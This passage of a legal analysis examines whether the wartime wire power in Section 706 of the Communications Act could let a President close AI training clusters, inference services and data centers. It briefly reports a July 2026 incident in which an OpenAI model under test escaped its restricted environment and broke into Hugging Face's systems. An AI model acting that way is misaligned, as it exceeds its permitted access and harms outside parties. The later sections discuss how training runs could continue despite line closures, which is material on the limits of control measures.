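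The newer definitions may still help a judge interpret the older one. Every information service involves some transmission, because its definition includes the words "via telecommunications", and this favors the government. But the same phrase presents transmission as the means by which a company delivers some other capability. An owner could argue that Congress regarded processing and transmission as different things, and that the transmission is, if anything, incidental to the processing, whereas the 1934 definition requires the processing to be "incidental" to the transmission. The argument is respectable, but judges are often wary of using a 1996 definition to interpret words that Congress enacted in 1934 and 1942.

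### The Sixth Circuit's net neutrality decision

After *Brand X*, the FCC reclassified broadband Internet access as a telecommunications service in 2015, an information service in 2018 and a telecommunications service again in 2024. Net neutrality rules, which stop Internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic, depend on this classification because the strongest versions impose carrier duties.

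On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals set aside the 2024 rules in *In re MCP No. 185*, holding unanimously that broadband providers offer an information service. The court interpreted the 1996 definitions itself because the Supreme Court had ruled six months earlier, in *Loper Bright*, that courts may no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

The FCC had argued that a broadband provider only moves data, connecting customers to companies such as Netflix and Google that store and process it. The court answered that a company can offer a "capability" for retrieving information without owning the information, and that broadband does this by letting customers fetch pages and films from computers elsewhere. An ordinary telephone line, by contrast, carries only what the speakers say. The judges accepted that broadband providers use telecommunications, but they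 asked whether the providers also offer customers the ability to do more. That reasoning is in tension with the claim that broadband's new status leaves AI companies with no telecommunications to use.

The decision immediately affected net neutrality but bears only indirectly on Section 706. The court decided which duties the FCC could impose on Internet providers, without interpreting "wire communication" or considering any presidential power. A provider without those duties still runs cables that carry signals between distant points.

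The Sixth Circuit's 2025 ruling makes it harder to argue that information services are exempt from the wire power in subsection (d). Before the ruling, someone could have classified the broadband network as telecommunications and the computers it serves as information services. Under the court's reading, both the network and the cloud services reached through it provide information services. If that label exempted a facility from subsection (d), a broadband company's own fiber network would be exempt too, though it is about as clear a facility for wire communication as exists today.

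The label does matter for the wartime priority orders in subsection (a), which apply only to carriers. If broadband is not a carrier service, a President would have trouble using subsection (a) to make an Internet provider put military traffic ahead of everyone else's. The President might still be able to close or take over the same provider under subsection (d), which would be odd because priority is the milder demand. That result follows from the different words Congress used in the two subsections, though a court could decline to read the statute that way.

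### What the FCC has done about AI

The FCC's recent work on AI has concerned state legislation and began before the executive order of December 2025. In July 2025, the White House published an AI action plan that gave the agency the task of reviewing whether state laws interfere with its duties under the Communications Act, as Neenan (2025) reported in *FCC Reviewing State AI Laws Under White House Plan*. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, included the question in an inquiry into state and local rules that slow the laying of cable.

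The FCC opened that inquiry on September 30, 2025. It asked whether it should eventually examine "state or local laws seeking to govern or limit uses of AI", according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026). The legal basis would be Section 253 of the Act, which bars state and local requirements that prohibit telecommunications service or have that effect. The FCC's theory was that a state AI law might interfere with building or running a telecommunications network. It was not proposing to treat AI as a form of communication.

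Commenters on the FCC's inquiry disagreed about whether the agency's authority over telecommunications extends to state AI laws. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association whose members build networks, asked the FCC to confirm that Section 253 protects fiber carrying both AI applications and telecommunications, and to override state AI laws that effectively prohibit a covered service. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia replied that the inquiry went far beyond the FCC's authority. State AI laws deal with matters such as rent-setting and consumer scams, and Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* quotes the attorneys general as arguing that none was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks.

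President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 directed the FCC to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, one that would override conflicting state laws. At a Senate hearing six days later, FCC Chairman Brendan Carr said the agency would open the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", while Commissioner Anna Gomez called its authority "very dubious", FedScoop reported.

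The FCC's task is not due until 90 days after the Commerce Department identifies objectionable state AI laws. Commerce was supposed to publish a list of those laws by March 11, 2026, but had not done so by April 24, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

In its cable inquiry, the FCC proposed four rules on June 25, 2026. They would give states and cities 120 days to act on permits, limit their fees, count free services they demand from builders toward those limits, and stop them from adding requirements on the grounds that a telecommunications line might also carry other services. None of the four proposals in the FCC's *Build America* (2026) concerns AI laws, and Carr's accompanying statement does not mention AI. The agency said it was still evaluating complaints about particular state and local requirements and might open cases on its own initiative. The last round of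 comments closed on November 5.

The FCC's proposal on mixed-use lines is the most relevant to data centers. The agency tentatively concluded that Section 253 applies whenever a company builds infrastructure that *can* provide telecommunications service, whatever else travels over it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026) notes that this may be broader than the traditional approach, which looked at what a network actually carried. A government lawyer could similarly argue that Section 706 covers a facility because it can communicate, even if communication is a small part of its use. But Section 253 protects the "ability" to provide a service, and Section 706(d) does not use that word. The FCC was also discussing cables and the equipment along their routes, which is much less infrastructure than a whole building of computers.

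By the end of November 2026, the FCC had apparently not opened the proceeding on AI disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a November 29 review, identifies the year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws as the executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission rather than the FCC.

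Many specialists doubt that the FCC could adopt such a standard. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, notes that the agency had never claimed significant authority over AI development. The basic obstacle, in his view, is that AI is not a telecommunications service. Even Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports overriding state AI laws, concluded that the FCC was highly unlikely to succeed.

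These doubts do not apply directly to the wire power, because the FCC would need authority to write rules for AI companies and displace state law, while a President acting under subsection (d) would need a facility for wire communication and a valid proclamation. The disclosure proceeding could still affect the argument over what counts as a facility for wire communication. If the FCC relied on ancillary jurisdiction to regulate AI models, it would first have to find that AI services fall within the Act's general coverage of communication by wire or radio. Government lawyers defending the closure of an inference center would cite that finding, although after *Loper Bright* a judge could reject it.

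## Whether the power reaches the Internet

In 2010, senators and Obama administration officials argued about whether Section 706 already let a President shut down the Internet. Critics of a pending cybersecurity bill called such a power a "kill switch". The dispute is the closest earlier attempt to apply the 1942 wording to computer networks. Most participants worried about attacks arriving over a network, so they discussed the network far more than the computers connected to it.

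The "switch" was always a figure of speech, which *Building Cyber Walls* (West, 2021) uses for legal authority to make private companies shut down networks, or parts of the Internet, in an emergency. Laura West, an Army lawyer at U.S. Cyber Command writing in a personal capacity, counted more than 2,500 Internet service providers in the United States, about a dozen of which handled most of the traffic. West thought an order against particular computers or networks was much more likely than a national blackout.

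### The 2010 cybersecurity bill

Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, S. 3480, on June 10, 2010. It would have let the President declare a national cyber emergency and order the owners of the most critical infrastructure to take protective measures. When critics objected, the sponsors replied that the President already had a broader power under Section 706 and that their bill would make a President less likely to use that power.

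Lieberman and Collins put this most strongly in a fact sheet of June 23, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Myth vs. Reality* (2010), which quoted subsection (d) and called the President's authority "nearly unchecked". Lieberman was more careful in an opening statement the next day, the committee's *S. 3480, The Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act*, which said that the President could "arguably" take over or shut down much of the nation's communications systems. Lieberman compared that power to a sledgehammer and the bill to a scalpel. Under the bill, emergency measures had to be the least disruptive feasible. They would expire after 30 days unless the President renewed them, and would need Congress's approval to last beyond 120.

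Some of the bill's defenders did not read Section 706 closely. Paller, in *President has had 'kill switch' for communications since 1934*, accused the press of falling for lobbyists' claims about the bill and quoted a passage of the older law as proof. That passage comes from subsection (c), the radio power. It covers only the suspension of rules for devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and contains nothing about closing a wire network.

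The sponsors also cited June 15 testimony by Philip Reitinger, a senior Department of Homeland Security official. In the sentence Lawfare quotes, Reitinger said that Section 706 and other laws "already address Presidential emergency authorities" and that Congress should adjust them if necessary instead of passing an overlapping law. That sentence does not mention the Internet or any particular subsection, but Lawfare took the administration to be claiming enough authority to direct Internet service providers. According to the fact sheet, the testimony meant that a President would rely on Section 706, among other laws, during a cyberattack.

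West argues that much of the later literature relies on this testimony. Most scholars who say the President can shut down the Internet cite it. West found no sign that Congress as a whole accepted the claim. The executive branch had first listed the Communications Act as a source of presidential authority in cyberspace only a year earlier, in a 2009 White House policy review.

In *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), its December 15 report on the bill, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs said the federal government believed it "may have" authority under Section 706 to direct the private sector's response to a cyber emergency. The committee itself understood the section to let the President take over wire communications and, if he chose, "shut a network down".

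This is the clearest congressional statement that the wire power reaches computer networks, but a court would probably give it limited weight. The committee was describing a law that a different Congress had passed 68 years earlier. It cited Section 706 as a whole, without discussing the definition of wire communication. It was also arguing for a new bill, which never passed, so it had a reason to present existing law as both drastic and incomplete.

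### Companies outside the communications sector

The committee also said it was "not clear" whether the President could order anything less than a shutdown. Its examples were an order to block a particular malicious signature (a pattern that identifies harmful traffic) and an order for a company outside the communications sector, such as an electricity generator, to protect its own networks.

The same report describes how heavily the electricity industry relies on networks. Staff at a company's headquarters could operate a distant substation from a keyboard. In an experiment called Aurora, the Department of Homeland Security showed that instructions sent over the Internet could make a generator destroy itself. The committee therefore knew that power plants contained networked computers, but it still placed the plants outside the communications sector. On the most literal reading of subsection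 (d), those computers would make a plant a facility for wire communication.

Like the power plant, an AI developer uses networks constantly, but its business is making something else. Federal infrastructure planners also treat information technology and communications as separate sectors. If a President's authority stops at the communications sector, a company that trains models on its own machines has a good argument that the authority doesn't cover it. That argument is weaker for a company that also runs a large fiber network.

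Relying on the committee's doubt has two problems. First, Section 706 does not use the word "sector", and the House committee behind the wire power wanted that power to reach the private wires of companies in other businesses.

The second is that the Senate committee was discussing an order to *protect* a network, while subsection (d) authorizes closing a facility and does not mention protective measures. A government lawyer could argue that the committee doubted only the type of order and had no view on which buildings the President may close. That is a fair reading of the sentence, but it does not explain why the committee chose a power plant as its example. If only the type of order mattered, a telephone company would have served just as well.

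### Net neutrality and the war power

In *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, David Opderbeck (2013) observed that many people who feared a presidential kill switch also supported net neutrality rules, which required the FCC to have broad jurisdiction over the Internet. He warned that this jurisdiction might bring "a vast executive power" with it, because Section 706 belongs to the same Act.

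The argument depends on the definition of communication by wire or radio, which limits both the FCC's jurisdiction and the President's powers. A lawyer who persuades a court in an FCC case that Internet service meets the definition will find it hard to argue the opposite in a case about war powers. In Opderbeck's worst case, a President would repeat what Wilson did in World War I, when he put the country's radio stations under the Navy.

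POTs and PANs' *Courts Kill Net Neutrality* reports that the Sixth Circuit has since struck down the FCC's latest net neutrality rules. The ruling weakens Opderbeck's argument only a little, because the wire power does not depend on how the FCC classifies broadband.

Opderbeck did not think the Act plainly gave the President unlimited control of the Internet. He separated the parts of Section 706 that depend on existing FCC regulations from those that may operate without them, and considered whether the statute's terms or other principles could limit the power. He concluded that Congress should define and limit the power, taking account of the type of emergency measure and the layer of the network it affects.

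Engineers describe networks in layers, with cables and radio links at the bottom, the system that addresses and routes data above them, and applications such as email and websites at the top. Cutting a data center's fiber acts on the bottom layer, while ordering a company to stop answering users' questions with a particular AI model acts on the top layer and could leave every cable working. Opderbeck proposed this layered scheme for new legislation, so a court would not find it in the present statute. But it shows why someone might accept that Section 706 covers the Internet's cables and still doubt that it covers everything people do with them.

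### The argument that the Act is not a kill switch

West disagrees with the scholars who think Section 706 settles the matter, and calls existing authority "wholly inadequate" for isolating or shutting down computers in a major cyberattack. One reason is that few cyberattacks would amount to the state or threat of war that triggers the power. West also argues in a footnote that the wire power does not apply to the Internet at all, because the Internet belongs to a separate category, "electronic communications", which lies outside the Communications Act.

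The footnote cites the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a wiretapping law from 1986. That law distinguishes wire communications from electronic ones, but it limits wire communications to transmissions that contain the human voice. Writing and data sent by cable count as electronic. A telegram would be an electronic communication under that definition, so telegraph lines would fall outside a power that Congress created partly to control them. The 1934 definition expressly includes writing and signals, so the later wiretapping terms don't help much in interpreting it.

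West's practical argument is stronger. In 2012, the Justice Department obtained court permission to take over servers in the United States that criminals had used to spread malicious code. It then relied on court orders and the voluntary help of Internet providers to cut off infected computers, which took many months. West presents the case as evidence that the government needs a faster procedure. The case also shows that federal officials went to a judge when they wanted control of particular computers connected to the network. But they could not have used subsection (d) even if it covered the servers, because the President had not proclaimed a threat of war.

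West wants Congress to write a new law, preferably one that creates a national program to quarantine infected systems. An uncertain power could be worse than none in a crisis, because officials might lose time arguing about whether it applies.

West lists Karson Thompson among the scholars who believe the President already has shutdown authority. *Not Like an Egyptian* (Thompson 2011) takes its title from the events of January 28, 2011, when Egypt's government cut off the Internet during mass protests. Thompson cites two competing accounts of how it did so. In one, someone flipped a breaker at a Cairo Internet exchange point, where separate networks connect and pass traffic to one another. In the other, the government told each Internet provider to disconnect itself.

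Section 706 would fit the first method better. An exchange point connects networks roughly as a telephone exchange connects callers, so closing one would resemble what Congress had in mind in 1942. Neither method involved shutting down the computers that Egyptians were trying to reach.

Thompson was also skeptical of officials' stories about cyberattacks, including one about a computer worm that infected an Ohio nuclear plant in 2003. The plant had already been offline for nearly a year, and nobody traced a power cut to the worm. Such exaggeration matters under Section 706 because the President decides whether a closure is necessary.

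Tom Wheeler is concerned about how a President might abuse the power. In his Brookings Institution commentary, *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat to shut down the internet?*, he called an informed public "the first defense against authoritarian abuse". That is a political safeguard and does not help decide which facilities the statute covers. Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted its 2015 net neutrality rules, which relied on the kind of jurisdiction that Opderbeck had warned about two years earlier.

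### Secret plans for using Section 706

The White House has also prepared to use Section 706. Since the Eisenhower administration, officials have kept draft orders, called presidential emergency action documents, ready for a President to sign in a catastrophe such as a nuclear attack. No complete draft has ever become public. But the George W. Bush Presidential Library has released more than 500 pages about reviews of the documents that took place between 2004 and 2008, and withheld another 6,000 as classified. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) describes the released pages.

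At least one of the draft orders was designed to carry out Section 706, and it apparently predated the Bush administration. The records suggest the administration added three more on the same subject. By 2008 there were 56 emergency action documents in all.

In the same pages, a National Security Council official wrote that the statute was "very broad", and according to another note it extends beyond the common carriers under FCC jurisdiction. That agrees with the 1941 House report, which mentioned private wires. But the second note doesn't show that officials thought the power covered computers, because a company can own a cable without being a carrier. The notes aren't a formal legal opinion, and the draft orders remain secret. The Brennan Center says only that a President "willing to test the limits" might read the words to include the Internet.

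Actual practice is no more helpful. Frederick Joyce, in JURIST, described Section 706 as rarely if ever invoked.

### Bills to narrow the power

Members of Congress have tried to repeal or restrict the section. In September 2020, Senators Rand Paul, Ron Wyden and Gary Peters introduced the *Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020*, and Representatives Tulsi Gabbard and Thomas Massie introduced the same bill in the House. It would have removed the radio and wire powers by deleting subsections (c) through (g), but kept the wartime rules on priority messages and obstruction.

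The bill's text does not list the services it was meant to protect, but its sponsors named several. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Peters and Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Unplug Internet 'Kill Switch'* mentions email, text messages and the Internet, along with television, radio and telephone networks. In a news release that beSpacific reposted, Gabbard said the existing law gives the President nearly unchallenged authority to "control computer systems". Hers is the broadest description by any of the sponsors and comes closest to describing a data center. But people who want to repeal a law have good reason to make it sound as alarming as possible, and Gabbard's remark is not an analysis of the words "wire communication".

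Neither version advanced after it was referred to committee, according to LegiScan's *Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020* (2020). The House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and the Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee.

Representative Anna Eshoo proposed keeping the power but placing much tighter conditions on it. Her office's paper, *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, focuses on Internet service providers, which a President might order to "cease operations indefinitely". It says nobody can shut down the Internet itself, because it is decentralized, but that such an order would have much the same effect for Americans.

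The bill, which did not become law, would have let a President act only against an imminent and specific threat to life or national security, and only by the least restrictive means. An order would have lapsed 48 hours after the President notified congressional leaders unless three-fifths of each chamber approved it, including a quarter of the minority party. *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Eshoo, adds that customers as well as providers could have claimed compensation for their losses. It also says that nothing in the bill should be read as expanding the President's existing authority, so passing it would not have confirmed that Section 706 covers the Internet.

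Nobody appears to have introduced a successor to either bill in 2025 or 2026. In GBH's April 2025 interview, *How a century old law could be used to assert presidential control*, Matthew Conaty said he was not aware of anyone pushing for reform and that the important scholarship dated from the kill switch debate 10 to 15 years earlier.

### From the line to the computer at its end

The Internet's cables and the equipment that directs traffic over them probably fall under the wire power. A router reads the address on each packet of data and sends it toward its destination, which is "forwarding" in the words of the Act's definition. The main textual argument against this, in West's footnote, would also exclude the telegraph.

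The definition depends on what equipment does for a transmission. Even if the President may close a building full of routers, it does not follow that he may close a building full of other computers on the same network. Suppose two identical computers are each at the end of a line. One holds employees' email until they collect it, and the other receives employees' hours and calculates their pay. The first does much the same job as a telegraph office holding messages for collection. The second receives messages only so that it can do the payroll.

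The government's best reply is that the definition also includes "receipt," and the payroll computer must receive the hours before it can calculate anything. As with the television receiver, this argument supports covering the machine while data is arriving. It is harder to extend to the calculation, which can continue with the cable unplugged.

Authority to shut down a whole network would not by itself let the President shut down one computer on it, though someone might argue that the larger power includes the smaller. A payroll computer keeps running when its network is closed, even though it can't communicate. Shutting down the computer also stops the payroll work, so that power needs its own support in the statute.

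The kill switch debate provides very little of that support. Lieberman referred to communications systems, the Senate committee referred to networks, and Eshoo referred to Internet service providers. In a footnote, West lists "shutting down data centers" as one way to interrupt Internet traffic, along with acting through service providers and long-distance networks. The list concerns what is technically possible, and West does not say that Section 706 authorizes any of these methods.

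## Applying the words to training clusters, inference services and cloud regions

An AI training cluster is harder to distinguish from its network than a payroll computer is, because the cluster's thousands of processors share one calculation and pass partial results to each other over cables for weeks. Whether subsection (d) covers an AI facility therefore depends a good deal on how its owner has built and connected it. A President could also close only the lines that connect the computers to the outside world.

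### A training cluster in one building

Microsoft's AI data center near Atlanta began operating in October 2025. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the design can connect hundreds of thousands of NVIDIA processors in a single network with links of 800 gigabits per second. Microsoft gave the building two floors because stacking the racks shortens the cables.

The building's two-floor design supports the government's argument. If the word "for" refers to a building's purpose, carrying signals between processors is one purpose of this building, because its designers arranged the racks to suit the wiring. On the broad reading, it is enough that the signals travel by cable from one machine to another.

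The owner would answer that all these machines are one machine. Microsoft describes the site as a "massive supercomputer". The parts of any computer exchange signals over wires, but few people would call it wire communication when a desktop computer's processor reads a number from memory over a few centimeters of copper. The cables in a cluster are longer but do much the same job. If they make the building a facility for wire communication, then a desktop computer with no network connection is one too.

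The owner could also cite *Goldman v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in April 1942, three months after Congress added the wire power. Federal agents had held a listening device against an office wall and heard a lawyer talking into a telephone. The lawyer argued that they had violated section 605 of the Act, which prohibited intercepting and divulging communications. The Court quoted the definition of wire communication and rejected the argument. The Act protected a message "throughout the course of its transmission", and words spoken in a room were not yet in transmission. Likewise, a written telegram became a communication only when the sender handed it to the telegraph company.

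On that reading, the definition excludes whatever a processor does before it sends a result or after it receives one, which is nearly all the calculation in a training run. Edwards took a similar view of television sets in 2005. But *Goldman* was about eavesdropping, and the Court had no reason to consider what makes a building a facility. In 1967 the Court also abandoned *Goldman*'s constitutional reasoning, though not its reading of the Act.

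The argument against coverage is stronger here, at least for the processors and the building as a whole. The switches between the racks are harder to classify because they mainly forward signals.

### How much of the traffic stays inside

The connection capacities that companies publish give a rough idea of how much data moves inside a cluster and how much can leave it. NVIDIA lists figures for its Vera Rubin rack, which holds 72 AI processors. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes the network for a cluster that will occupy several buildings and use a gigawatt of power. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports an experiment in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions.

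| Connection | Capacity, gigabytes per second |
|---|---|
| Among the 72 processors in one NVIDIA rack | 216,000 |
| Between that rack and the data center's network | 32,400 |
| Between a pair of Meta's data center regions | 2 million to 6 million |
| Between regions in Google's experiment | 0.25 to 0.6 |

These are maximum rates, and the companies may not all count them in the same way. Still, the processors in one rack can exchange six to seven times as much data with each other as the rack can exchange with everything else. At Meta, capacity drops again, by a ratio of about 4.5 to 1, where a building's network meets the layer that joins the buildings. Meta's links between regions match the internal capacity of only roughly 10 to 30 NVIDIA racks, while a cluster of 20,000 processors would fill nearly 280 racks.

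An inference service that handles text needs far less. A thousand-word answer is about six kilobytes, so a line at the top of Google's range could carry around 100,000 such answers per second.

A government lawyer would emphasize the internal bandwidth figures. NVIDIA (2026) claimed "more bandwidth than the entire internet" when it announced the rack in January, though the figure it gave then was somewhat higher than the one it lists now. These numbers look decisive under the modest version of the broad reading, which requires communication to be a large part of what a building does.

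But the amount of data a facility moves is a poor guide to what it is for, and the definition sets no minimum or maximum. A busy telegraph office in 1942 sent less data in a year than one of these racks can move in a thousandth of a second, yet the telegraph office is the better example of a facility for wire communication. A text inference service that exchanges messages with the public all day would also move far less data than a training cluster with no outside users.

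The amount of traffic also depends on engineering choices. In Google's simulations, a conventional training method needed 198 gigabits per second between sites, while the new method needed 0.84. In real training runs, the two methods produced models of nearly equal accuracy. A legal test based on traffic could therefore let a company take its sites outside the statute by changing its software. Traffic may be useful evidence of what a building does, but it shouldn't determine whether the statute applies.

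### Traffic that never crosses a state line

The owner of a single cluster might also rely on the interstate limit in section 152(a), since a signal between two racks in Georgia stays within the state.

In 1939, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in a wiretapping case. Federal prosecutors in New York had used 76 intercepted telephone calls to convict several people of cheating insurance companies. Nobody showed that any of the calls had crossed a state line. The government argued that the Communications Act protected only interstate and foreign messages, and warned that 98% of telephone communication was intrastate.

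In *Weiss et al. v. United States* (1939), the US Supreme Court reversed the convictions. Two clauses of section 605 referred to "any interstate or foreign communication", but the interception clause referred to "any communication". The Court refused to treat the difference as an accident. It accepted that the FCC can regulate only interstate and foreign communication, but found that this limit did not control the meaning of section 605 because the section gave the FCC no power.

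Section 706 has the same pattern, because the words "interstate or foreign communication" appear in subsection (b) but not in (d), which grants powers to the President. The government would be relying on *Weiss*, although it lost that case. Congress wrote (d) only two years after the decision, so the drafters had reason to know how the Court would read "any".

*Weiss* is an imperfect analogy for a cluster. The tapped lines carried both local and interstate calls, and the defendants argued that a wiretapper cannot tell them apart. That argument does not apply to cables between two racks, which carry no interstate messages. Part (1) of subsection (d) also concerns the FCC's rules, which the interstate limit does affect. But the Court relied mainly on the wording, and parts (2) and (3), which cover closing and takeover, do not depend on any FCC rule.

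The objection is therefore weak, and almost no data center with an outside line could use it anyway. But defeating it helps the government only a little, because the government still has to show that signals between racks are wire communication. If they are, it probably doesn't matter that they are local.

### A company's own closed cluster

Some developers train models on their own machines for their own use. Having no customers is a weak defense, since the wire power apparently covers private wires and does not require a service to the public. If a closed cluster has a private line to the company's offices, the President can probably close that line.

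The harder case is an air-gapped cluster, which has no outside connection. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a model with reduced safeguards when the model escaped its restricted environment, reached the Internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ramzanali's Senate testimony mentions an air gap as one precaution OpenAI could have taken.

In an air-gapped building, every cable begins and ends inside. The government could rely only on signals between the processors, so it would have to claim that a computer communicates with itself. This is the weakest case for coverage. The President's power is therefore weakest over the most secretive developer, which might seem perverse, although a careful developer would also use an air gap for a dangerous test.

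### An inference service that answers remote users

A company that runs a model for remote users has a much closer connection to communication, because it cannot serve them while the line is down. Two of the definition's examples of incidental services, "receipt" and "delivery", also fit its work. The government might compare the service to the telephone time services of the 1930s, where a machine read out the time to callers. That machine existed only to answer calls, so it would be strange to say it had nothing to do with telephone communication.

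The owner would instead compare the service to a brokerage that gives advice by telephone. The broker works out the advice before sending it by wire, and giving it by telephone does not make the brokerage a telephone facility. *Goldman* helps the owner, since an answer that the processors are still generating has not yet begun its transmission. The model's role in creating the answer also helps, and it is the reason the service probably counts as an information service under the 1996 definitions.

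What the model does for its users may matter too. Ramzanali notes that some emergency call centers use AI to identify a caller's language, transfer the call to the right person, and reduce background noise. Such a model works on the call itself, and "services incidental to such transmission" fairly describes its work. A model that drafts a contract for someone in another city is more like the stockbroker.

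For a general chatbot or coding service, the owner has the slightly better argument about the processors, but the case is much closer than for the training cluster. The routers and servers that receive questions and send out answers probably fall under the power whether or not the processors do.

### A cloud region that also hosts email, calls and messaging

Section 706 more plausibly reaches an ordinary cloud data center than a dedicated AI site. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, infrastructure manager Alistair Speirs says a traditional data center runs "millions of separate applications for multiple customers". Some of those applications are likely to be email, voice calls or messaging. A mail server does much the same job as a telegraph office, so at least some of the equipment there belongs to a facility for wire communication.

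The owner would want "facility" to cover only that equipment, as a judge might read it to cover only the printer room in a newspaper building. But a cloud provider may have no separate room for such equipment, because its software assigns work to whichever machines are free. The same machine might relay messages in the morning and help train a small model in the afternoon. The government could therefore argue that the whole building is the smallest unit it can sensibly close.

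The owner has a better argument about the region, because subsection (d) permits the closing of "any facility or station", which suggests looking at the region's buildings one at a time. A provider can usually find out which buildings run its mail and calling systems. A hall of AI processors that handles no messages should be treated like any other training cluster, even if the company's email service runs next door.

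So the argument for coverage is stronger for a building that handles a good share of the region's messages than for the others. As a result, an AI developer renting machines in a general-purpose building is more exposed to a closure than one with its own building. Hospitals and retailers whose records and websites run on neighboring machines would also be exposed.

### A building where carriers connect their networks

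Carriers often join their networks in shared buildings, which are the closest modern equivalent of the telephone exchange of 1942. Each carrier brings its cables to a common space, called a meet-me room, where short cables called cross-connects link one company's equipment to another's. According to TeckNexus' *FCC eyes ban on Chinese telco interconnection*, Internet traffic between networks, voice calls, text messages and companies' private links depend on these connections.

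If an AI company rents a few racks in a building used for wire communication, the government could argue that the whole building is a single facility and that an order closing it covers everything inside. An order closing a telephone exchange in 1942 would likewise have closed a lunch counter in its lobby.

The AI company would reply that it has its own lease and machines behind a locked door. It would argue that the facility is the meet-me room with the carriers' equipment, and that communication is easy to separate from computing here, unlike in the cloud region. That is a good reply if the AI company takes up most of the building. If it is a minor tenant, the government has the better argument, because the building as a whole exists to connect networks.

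But the President would have to judge it necessary to cut off every carrier in the building to stop an AI model running on a few racks. Unplugging the AI company's cross-connects would isolate it with far less damage.

### One training run over several sites

Microsoft has linked its Atlanta site to another in Wisconsin so that both can work on the same training run. The sites are about 700 miles and five states apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. The link is part of a dedicated network with 120,000 miles of fiber. Microsoft laid some of the fiber new and reused some it had acquired years earlier.

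Section 706 clearly reaches the fiber, because it carries signals between distant points in different states. Microsoft's ownership doesn't change that, just as a railroad's ownership of its telegraph line didn't matter in 1941. The section also clearly reaches the amplifiers and routers along the way, because they exist to keep the signals moving.

The statute's words are harder to apply to the two buildings. Microsoft says that if one part of the system is slow, the rest sit idle. The government could argue that the buildings and the fiber form one installation, because neither building can do its part of the job without the line.

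But the steel mill also depended on its telegrams, and that did not make it a wire facility. Microsoft's reason for building so far apart also helps the owner. The company could not find the land and electricity it needed in one place, so it uses long-distance communication to get more computing. The government clearly has the better argument about the fiber and its equipment. The owner still has the better argument about the processors, though by a smaller margin than for a cluster in one building.

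### Closing the lines instead of the computers

A President who wanted to avoid the argument about processors could close only the network connections. For example, an order could cover every cable that carries data into one AI data center, along with the routers at the edge of the building, while leaving the electricity on.

1. Remote users can no longer send questions, so the inference service stops almost at once. Its processors still work but have nothing to answer.
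2. A model inside can no longer act on outside computers, as OpenAI's did in July.
3. A training run shared with other sites loses this site's contribution. With conventional methods, the other sites have to wait, and the whole run stalls.
4. A training run that fits inside the building continues, provided that its data and software are already there. Engineers can no longer monitor it from their offices, but they can drive to the site.

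The finished model could also be moved despite the order, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

Even the effect on shared runs may not last. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes Google's method, which gives each group of processors its own copy of the model. Each group trains on its own share of the data and sends pieces of its copy to a central program in the background. The program merges the pieces from the groups that respond and sends the result back. It needs only a minimum number of groups, so a missing one does not hold up the others. In Google's tests, training continued after whole groups dropped out, and those groups later rejoined.

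Google caused those losses with artificial hardware failures, but a cut cable should affect the central program in much the same way. Closing the line to one site would then slow the run without ending it. Closing the lines to the central program would stop the merging, but each site would still have a copy of the model and could continue alone. A company using a conventional method could also restart from a saved copy at any site that was large enough. The order would delay training, and the length of the delay would depend on the size of the largest single site.

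The President would also have to find every connection a training run could use. Google's experiment used 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Douillard considers achievable over existing Internet connections between data centers. Closing a company's dedicated fiber would not be enough if the run could switch to an ordinary commercial line. Google's model was small compared with the largest models, which have trillions of parameters, and Meta and Microsoft are still building links with far more capacity. Runs that need such links would be much easier to stop.

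A bolder order would close the switches inside the building, which would halt even a run in a single cluster because the processors could not combine their results. The government would call the switches network equipment, and the definition does list "forwarding". The owner could respond that they are parts of a computer. The hardware supports this to some extent, because NVIDIA's newest switches for use inside a rack perform part of the calculation as data passes through. That would reopen the argument about whether a cluster communicates with itself, this time over a smaller piece of equipment, so the safe version of the indirect route would not cover switches inside the building.

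An order's effect on other services depends on whose lines it closes. Microsoft's dedicated network also supports OpenAI and Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so closing it could disrupt services that had nothing to do with the dangerous run. A carrier's cable may serve a whole town as well as the data center. In a cloud region, closing the outside lines would cut off the hospital's records and the retailer's website almost as thoroughly as closing the buildings.

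The FCC is considering a similar peacetime measure. In spring 2026 it asked whether to prohibit carriers from connecting to data centers and other facilities owned by companies on its Covered List of equipment and services that pose a national security risk. The FCC would rely on its power over carriers' unreasonable practices, which it can use without a proclamation of war. The rule would restrict carriers without shutting down the computers. It would not affect an American AI company that is not on the list, and it might not affect private fiber, because it would apply to telecommunications carriers.

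| Facility | Best argument for coverage | Best argument against | Which is stronger | Effect of closing only the outside lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster in one building | Processors constantly exchange signals by cable | The cluster is one computer, and its purpose is calculation | Against, though the internal switches are less certain | The run continues; remote monitoring stops |
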